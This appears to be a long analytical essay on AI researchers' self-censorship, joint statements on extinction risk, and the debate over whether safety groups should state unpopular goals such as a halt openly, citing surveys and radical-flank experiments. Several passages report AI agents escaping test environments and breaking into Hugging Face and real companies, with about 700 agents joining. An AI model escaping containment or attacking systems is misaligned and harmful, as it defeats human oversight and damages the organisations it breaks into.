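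That October, a congressional aide accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, most of them on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and cancelled none.

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) asked the researchers whose grants had come under attack how they had changed their work since. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then used the interviews to design a survey for all 162, of whom 82 completed it.

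| Reaction | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Agreed that the controversy had created a "chilling effect" | 71% |
| Removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from later NIH proposals | 51% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
| Moved to a more secure job, left the country or left academic research | 5% (four people) |

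Kempner writes in the summary that a quarter of the researchers eliminated whole topics, but that figure seems to include the 7% who only reframed their studies. Most of the researchers who cut words considered the change cosmetic, and NIH staff often advised them to make it. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". As a result, nobody could use keyword searches to check whether the NIH was funding less research on sex.

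Some people reacted with defiance. About 10% said they felt proud to see their names on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But even the researchers who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored themselves in some way. The AI campaigners who became more outspoken after OpenAI's subpoenas might also be censoring themselves on other subjects.

Kempner acknowledged that her study could not prove the controversy caused these changes. She had no comparison group, and participants were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier. Her sample may also have been skewed in both directions, since three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk. Even if nobody who ignored the survey had changed anything, about 26% of all 162 researchers would have cut words and 9% would have dropped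 a study, which are large effects given that nobody lost a grant because of the attack.

The percentages probably don't carry over to AI. The researchers believed that their critics had found them by searching a public database for keywords, so removing those words offered real protection. Removing keywords would give much less protection to an AI safety group whose main funder reads the whole proposal and knows the staff. Researchers at AI companies don't usually need grants, and many could easily find another job. The closest parallel is an American academic who wants federal money for work on AI and knows that NIST deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its research agreement.

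The general pattern of researchers changing their words more than their work is more likely to carry over. Three times as many health researchers changed their wording as dropped a study, and the American and British testing bodies also changed their language more than their work. But Kempner surveyed only people whom the critics had targeted, all of them successful enough to have won NIH grants, so she could not say how many graduate students saw the list and chose a different career.

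### How much AI researchers hold back

There is very little direct evidence of self-censorship among AI researchers, and nobody seems to have published a survey comparing what AI safety researchers believe in private with what they are willing to say in public. Psychologists have come closer to this in their own field. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* measured how much professors held back on ten contested conclusions, including some about sex differences and racial bias. More conservative professors censored themselves more on all ten.

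A list experiment could measure the gap between what AI researchers believe and what they say, without asking any of them to reveal which statements they agree with. Researchers at AI companies would be split at random into two groups. One would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other would do the same with those four plus "My employer should stop training more powerful models". If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of the second group would agree with the added statement. If only 15% said they agreed when asked directly with their names attached, about 25% would be hiding their view.

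Existing surveys measure researchers' private views but not whether they voice them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of thousands of AI researchers reports that in 2023 the median respondent saw a 5% chance of something like human extinction. Someone reading ordinary machine-learning papers would expect much less worry. But researchers who put the risk at 5% may stay off the subject because they have nothing useful to say about it, not because they are hiding their view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* adds that some researchers objected to how the survey framed its questions and to its funding links with effective altruism.

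A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and came to a different conclusion. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned. The team thought that mostly the less alarmed people were going unheard. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of opinion. Both surveys can be right, since a researcher may see a small chance of extinction and still worry more about other things.

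Few named researchers say they held back their own views. The best-known is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. His reason concerned his employer, not ridicule from colleagues. Joshua Achiam did criticise OpenAI's subpoenas, but his remark that he was possibly risking his career by doing so suggests the same kind of fear.

Other testimony is second-hand. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and claimed in a resignation thread that many executives and senior researchers, none of whom Coxon named, choose sensible-sounding words for the press. "I hear the same people express fear privately", Coxon wrote (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of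 AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

These replies confirm that the fear exists, and Marks's comment makes it more likely that senior people are the ones softening their language. But neither man said he had been hiding his own view. They also took a smaller risk than Coxon's exit suggests. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had by then signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development.

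### Who signed the joint statements

A joint statement can let researchers voice a view without any of them having to go first. This was an explicit aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that worried experts would know about one another's worries, and know that the others knew too.

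Roose reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the warning when it came out. The organisers first showed it to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached the leading companies, where some employees signed. This order fits the threshold model, since Hinton had little to lose and his name made signing safer for people with more to lose.

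Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. PBS quotes him as saying that many had been "silently speaking among each other". 9to5Mac (2023) wrote that the statement gave signers "safety in numbers" against ridicule. Hendrycks was in a good position to know, but he also wanted people to believe that the fear was widespread. He did not name anyone who had been afraid to speak.

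The threshold model does less well at explaining why company leaders signed some statements and not others.

| Statement | What it asked for | Response from leaders of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in developing the largest AI models | More than 1,000 people signed, but few from the leading companies |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk as a global priority, with no particular policy | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed; Meta's leaders did not |
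| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for developing ways to slow AI later if necessary | Anthropic's head and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed |

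Company leaders did not join the thousand people who signed the March 2023 letter, which would have stopped the leaders' own work. Two months later they signed a statement that committed them to nothing, which suggests that the content mattered to them as well as the number of signatures. Hendrycks told Roose he had kept the statement short because a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, and he wanted to unite people who disagreed about the details. A vaguer statement is easier to sign, but a signature on it reveals less about the signer's views.

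The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement drew far more varied supporters, including Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The company heads did not sign. They were competing to build the technology a ban would have covered, and may have thought the ban was wrong, so their absence does not show that they were hiding support for it.

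Nine months later, in July, many company employees signed a letter making a much milder request. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, which made it easy for their staff to sign. The October statement may have helped by making the July letter look moderate, but nobody has shown that it did.

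Some people who never signed anything were open about their views. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed the May 2023 statement when it came out, and he had been openly dismissing the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts his estimate of the risk, effectively zero, with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions that Meta's leaders had not signed but does not explain why.

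### Whether minds changed because the technology did

Perhaps researchers had not been hiding much, and spoke up because they had only just become worried. ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement, and it gave those who had thought dangerous AI was far away a good reason to reconsider.

Anonymous surveys offer a rough test of whether researchers changed their minds. If they had, private concern should have risen along with public concern. In 2022, before ChatGPT, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Nolan reports that the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. By 2023 public warnings had multiplied, but the median was again 5%, or 10% on one version of the question.

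This is the best evidence that the 2023 statement revealed worries people already had, but it is weak. The surveys covered the whole field, and most of the field did not sign the statement. A median can stay the same while a minority becomes much more frightened, and many of the signatories may well have been in that minority.

Changes in the technology explain the 2026 letter better. Its organisers published comments from some signatories on the website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and several describe surprise at the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". By the time Coxon resigned, models had also broken out of test environments and into real companies.

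John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. His is the reason that fits Granovetter's account. These comments can't show how much each reason mattered, since "the models got better" is easier to write under one's own name than "I was afraid of what my colleagues would say".

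The two explanations also work together. The earlier group of 100 got stuck at one speaker because nobody had a threshold of 1. If a startling new model made everyone slightly more worried and lowered every threshold by one, two people would now have a threshold of 1. They would speak, and the rest would follow until all 100 had spoken. Better technology would have set this off, but each of the 99 new speakers would have become only slightly more worried.

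As warnings become more common, some people may start to hide their doubts instead of their fears. An Anthropic researcher who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a thousand would disagree with what the company's chief executive and senior safety researchers have said publicly. That researcher could say so openly, keep quiet or sign the next letter to fit in. Axios also quotes critics of the AI companies who suspect a commercial motive too, since talk of dangerous power can make a product look valuable. Any survey of how worried AI researchers really are should therefore be anonymous and include those who have already signed a letter.

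## Whether safety groups should state unpopular goals openly

A safety group that wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI has to decide whether to say so in public. It can ask for the halt and explain that AI may otherwise kill everyone, or it can ask for something smaller, such as compulsory testing, and mention the larger goal only to people it trusts. Much of the argument since 2023 has been between people who agree about the danger, over how much of it to mention.

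These goals have more public support than one might expect. In an early survey of 2,444 American adults, an estimated 51% would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Talk of a halt is unpopular mainly with officials and AI companies, whose cooperation many safety groups need.

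### The case for caution

Advocates of caution think a small group has limited credibility. A legislator's aide may give an unknown group one short meeting, and if its strangest claim comes first, the aide may not listen to the rest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a worldwide halt, has often heard this advice. Its *Communications Strategy* (2024) describes people urging it to hoard "status and credibility points" and spend none of them on being weird.

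Giving an unpopular warning can add to a group's credibility if the warning comes true. A group that warned in 2023 that AI agents would break out of their tests gained credibility when some did so in 2026. This only works for warnings that can come true while people are still able to respond, so a group can't gain credibility this way from a correct warning about human extinction.

There is good evidence that an extreme goal reduces support for a group. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) gave about 1,100 people descriptions of invented animal rights groups. Average support was 4.46 for a group that wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 for one that wanted to end all consumption of animals.

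In March 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A MIRI employee who had helped to edit the article later called that wording a mistake, because MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it. Yet the article was *Time*'s most-visited page for a week. What counts as extreme can also change quickly. Two months after the article, the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

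Caution is also supposed to protect access. The head of a French think tank that works on AI risk says international bodies invite the group partly because they see it as a serious organisation rather than a campaign. But bluntness does not always prevent access. MIRI (2024) reports in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that its chief executive attended a 2023 Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the forum by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

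A group can also cut so much from its message to gain access that nothing of substance remains. About ten civil society groups, most of which had called for international "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials would dismiss the whole text if it named a risk the officials doubted. The final version named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The French think tank hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, though its head still considers the others' choice defensible.

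The last part of the case is that modest rules are achievable and a halt is not. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI. Voters also seem willing to support such rules without accepting the argument about extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservatives and liberals who supported six measures, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

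MIRI answers that ordinary politics will grind strong laws down into weak compromises, which will not stop the systems it fears. How much this matters depends on what the modest rules are worth. Suppose that cautious language raises the chance of a testing law by 20 percentage points, while blunt language raises the chance of a worldwide halt by one point. Let *m* be the amount by which the law would reduce the risk of extinction, and *h* the amount by which the halt would. Caution then does more good if:

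0.20*m* > 0.01*h*

Caution is better if the halt is worth less than 20 times as much as the law. Someone who thinks that testing would catch most dangerous models will choose caution. MIRI thinks that nothing short of a worldwide halt will work, so for MIRI *m* is close to zero, and bluntness is the better choice even if it hardly ever succeeds. Much of the dispute about tone comes from disagreement about whether modest rules would help.

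### The case for candour

The harshest attack on concealing unpopular goals is *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Leahy and Gabe of Conjecture, an AI company in London. They had talked to safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting progress towards human-level AI. They wrote that too many of these people privately wanted a halt but thought it infeasible, so argued for something else and kept quiet about their real aim.

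One argument for speaking up is that leaders cannot act on a danger nobody has explained to them. MIRI thinks politicians will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative will kill everyone, "including their children". But understanding may not be enough. A member of the European Parliament told campaigners for a pause that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. Warnings can also backfire, because a leader who accepts that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful may decide to build it first. Several of OpenAI's founders, for example, started the company because they took the danger seriously.

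Leahy and Gabe also consider hedging dishonest. To them, hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. Their main example was responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. They thought many safety researchers praised these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private wish for a halt, so when Leahy and Gabe called for a halt, people told them most of the safety community disagreed.

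A commenter on the forum version objected that most people would not call this lying, and that backing a second-best policy is honest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they do not deny wanting $20.

The comparison works because the safety group has left the official with the wrong idea of what the problem is, while the wage campaigner has only withheld a preference. Hardly anyone would be shocked to learn that the campaigner wanted a $20 wage, but an official might well be shocked to learn that a group asking for better incident reports thought AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone.

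Some of the people under attack published their views the same month. Leahy and Gabe had called Paul Christiano, who worked on responsible scaling policies, "the loudest silence". Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that an enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk more than such policies, but would be difficult and costly. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would have the world pause if it were up to him, though he was less sure about a partial pause. Christiano still went on to become head of AI safety at the US testing centre. But both men were already prominent, and a junior researcher might reasonably have expected worse treatment.

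Stating a view openly can also make it more acceptable, because each respected person who states it makes it safer for the next, as the threshold model predicts. MIRI considers public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio pivotal in getting people to take extinction seriously in 2023. But people listened to them because of their decades of mainstream research, so a supporter of caution could say that they built their credibility in the ordinary way before using it. If the first person to state a view has a poor reputation, others may find the view easier to dismiss.

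### Salamon's distinction between PR and reputation

Salamon (2021), in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, offers a way to tell sensible caution from harmful caution. A group protects its reputation by picking a fixed standard and trying to be known for meeting it, as the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones* tries to be known for always paying its debts. A group managing public relations (PR) instead tries to guess which words might upset people and avoids them. Salamon thinks this has no natural limit, because a nervous group can always imagine someone else who might be upset, and that such a group tends to end up saying very little.

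Under this distinction, a group could choose not to open every meeting by talking about extinction. Its standard might be to make only claims it can support and always answer direct questions truthfully. It could then spend an hour discussing testing rules with a senator, but it would have to answer truthfully if the senator asked what worried it most. The joint submission that named no risks looks much more like PR, because the groups were trying to predict what unnamed officials might dislike.

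The distinction between honour and PR is harder to apply than it sounds. A group that meets its own standards can still lose its reputation if a newspaper convinces people that it hasn't met them. One later reviewer agreed that the two approaches differ but doubted that the words "honour" and "PR" would lead everyone to the right one. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, thought he was taking responsibility for his grants, while people who had lost funding thought he was avoiding embarrassment.

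### How MIRI moved from research to advocacy

MIRI decided to speak candidly after concluding that its research would not succeed in time. From 2013 it focused on the theory of how an ideal reasoner should behave, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's president, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

ChatGPT and GPT-4 then made MIRI more worried about AI, because the models were better than some of its staff had expected. MIRI also became more hopeful about the public, because politicians and ordinary readers took the danger more seriously than expected. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. By May 2024 its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It also made a more modest request, asking governments and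 companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical ability to stop development later.

MIRI gave three reasons for its bluntness. It thought audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. It also thought only the full message could justify such a drastic measure. Finally, many other groups were already taking the pragmatic approach, although MIRI said many of their staff privately agreed with it. MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations in the short term.

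MIRI was better placed than most groups to take that risk. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, thanks partly to large donations in 2020 and 2021, and that it expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. Writing a book also requires no cooperation from AI companies, whereas a group that tests their models could lose its access by calling for the companies to shut down. MIRI's choice is therefore some evidence that groups speak more freely when they have less to lose, though its leaders had already been blunt for years.

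Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change and wrote in a published dissent that MIRI was better suited to research. She thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected influencing those companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Nearly three years later, state laws have advanced further than her forecast might suggest, but no government has come close to a shutdown.

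A commenter raised a different danger. If MIRI put all its effort into saying that alignment is extremely hard, and researchers then seemed to make progress, people might stop believing MIRI about everything else. Even false progress could have this effect if most people couldn't tell it from real progress. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes anyway, and that if it turns out to be wrong, people *should* trust it less. That is close to Salamon's idea of reputation, but it also means that making a bold prediction puts that trust at risk.

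### What readers and listeners made of the book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its sales show that a blunt title can get attention, but not how many readers agreed with the argument.

The best measurement of its effect on opinion comes from a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

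The average estimate of the risk, assuming that AI development went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised theirs and none of whom lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The share of people who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

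These results suggest that stating the danger plainly can persuade people willing to listen for an hour, but they are very weak evidence about everyone else. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and already put the risk at about 50% before it began. There was no comparison group, and 40 people answered the first poll but not the second, perhaps because some of them had left unimpressed. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

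### Whether a radical wing helps or hurts moderates

Other safety groups have little reason to object to MIRI's bluntness if it harms only MIRI. It might even help them, because a group asking for compulsory testing looks reasonable next to one asking for a worldwide shutdown. But if officials decide that everyone who worries about AI is a fanatic, the other groups might lose influence too. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect, and most of their evidence comes from the climate movement.

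Simpson and colleagues tested the idea by describing two groups in turn. The first had moderate or radical goals, and moderate or radical tactics. The second was always the same moderate group, so any change in support for it had to come from what people had read about the first.

Other researchers have run similar tests. Social Change Lab, a British research group, surveyed the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles about violent, nonviolent and mixed movements. The other two experiments in the table are *They’re going too far*, from Austria, and *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, from France.

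| Test | People | What the radicals did | Support for the moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | About 1,100 | Blocked traffic and threw blood over meat lorries | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | About 1,650 | Damaged property and threw stones at cars | Rose from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale |
| Social Change Lab | 1,415 | Blocked a motorway | Support for the moderates' goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7% |
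| Dasch and colleagues, campus food | 485 | Used some violence | Rose |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | Used some violence | No clear gain, and support for the radicals fell |
| *They’re going too far* | 1,407 | Used radical climate tactics | Rose only when the moderates distanced themselves |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | 8,001 | Actions up to damaging infrastructure | No gain |

In both of Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics raised support for the moderates only slightly, by about 0.14 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the sample past five or six people in every 100. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easier to notice than in ordinary life.

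The motorway result is weaker than it looks, because a United Nations climate summit took place during the same fortnight. Average support for the moderate group, Friends of the Earth, rose by 0.06 points. Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Awareness of the protesters would therefore explain about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09), or only about a third of the rise. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protests, nevertheless presents the full increase, equivalent to two million people, as evidence for the radical flank effect in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026).

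The experiments also disagree about whether extreme protest harms the cause. In the French experiment, support for climate policies and willingness to join the movement fell further as protests became more extreme. Simpson and colleagues found no such damage, and neither did the Australian and British studies described in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), although extreme tactics did turn people against the activists. The French sample was by far the largest, so moderates should not count on a radical wing to help them.

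Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics increased support for moderates, but radical goals made practically no difference to it. The finding about goals is the most relevant to AI safety, because MIRI has a radical goal but uses ordinary tactics. It publishes books, gives interviews and has decided not to organise protests. If the result carries over, MIRI's call for a shutdown would neither help nor hurt a group that wants testing rules, and nearly all of the harm would fall on MIRI itself.

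The experimental finding may not carry over to AI safety, because opponents of AI regulation often present safety groups as a single network. None of these experiments included an opponent who kept telling people that the moderates and the radicals were the same. The Austrian result suggests that moderates could protect themselves by publicly rejecting the radicals. Leahy and Gabe complained that groups did this when they described their scaling policies as the pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing.

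### Tests of messages about AI risk

Research on AI messaging gives cautious groups a better argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of their own death, and they cite the title of MIRI's book as the kind of message that may be less effective for this reason.

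The method measures which messages people prefer, not whether any of them works. A person who found all 18 messages alarming would still have to choose a least compelling one in every round. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One badly received message, about an AI therapist, lowered the average for mental health, and a better-written warning about extinction might have scored higher. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to act on AI risk, and they were arguing for a strategy as well as testing one. Even so, a campaigner with 30 seconds of a stranger's attention would probably do better to talk about jobs.

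*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint from AI ethics that warnings about existential risk distract from present problems. Its three online experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. People who had read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about present problems. This answers one common objection to talking about extinction, but not the objection that people do not believe the warnings.

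The Engagious focus groups of July and August 2026 suggest what might convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and people who had dismissed the danger as fearmongering now found it plausible.

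Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no figures for the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. One simple explanation that fits the result is that conservatives who distrust technology executives have little reason to believe their warnings, whereas a break-in is evidence of danger whether or not executives are honest about their fears.

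### Did candour or events change politics in 2026?

By late 2026 powerful people were saying things that had once made MIRI seem extreme. After Jacob Coxon's resignation thread in September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed finding ways to pace AI development. The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Christiano, once "the loudest silence", told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports.

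The timing suggests that events led to the bill to ban superintelligence. MIRI's book came out in September 2025, and a month later the heads of the leading companies did not sign a call to prohibit superintelligence. The bill came almost a year after that call, once AI agents had attacked real companies. Most politicians could also see how fast the models were improving without reading a book.

However, some of the change came before that summer's incidents. By early July 2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, compared with a handful in early 2023. Advocates had spent those years explaining the danger to them, but the models had also been improving, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from each.

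People also need someone to explain events to them. Most people in the Engagious groups had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in, one of the biggest AI stories of the year, until the script described it. After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, the head of the French think tank found that government officials became more interested in cyberattacks. But many asked whether the news was just hype, and few went on to worry about losing control of AI.

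Coxon's candid thread probably did more to bring the danger to public attention than any safety group's campaign had. But it came after a summer of incidents that gave people a reason to believe it. In 2023, people might have seen the same thread as one more resignation over a private disagreement.

Cautious groups helped as well. METR, which relies on cooperation from AI companies, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 agents had joined it (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI might have been much less willing to cooperate with a group campaigning to shut it down. Blunt campaigners could use METR's findings, which they would have struggled to obtain themselves.

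Events probably decided when politicians began to act, while candid advocates had more influence on what they proposed. Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which campaigners had been demanding since 2025, although a frightened Congress could have asked only for better cybersecurity. The request in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* closely resembles the off-switch MIRI had wanted two years earlier. Neither resemblance proves influence, since people facing the same problem can reach the same idea independently. The legislators' staff could say where the proposals came from, but no published account explains this.

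Casar's full ban has not become law, and neither have the three other major bills described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), which would let the government block dangerous models without stopping all development. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. MIRI had feared that its goal would shrink in this way. But Casar had already proposed the full ban publicly, so anyone negotiating with him over the narrower one knows what he really wants.
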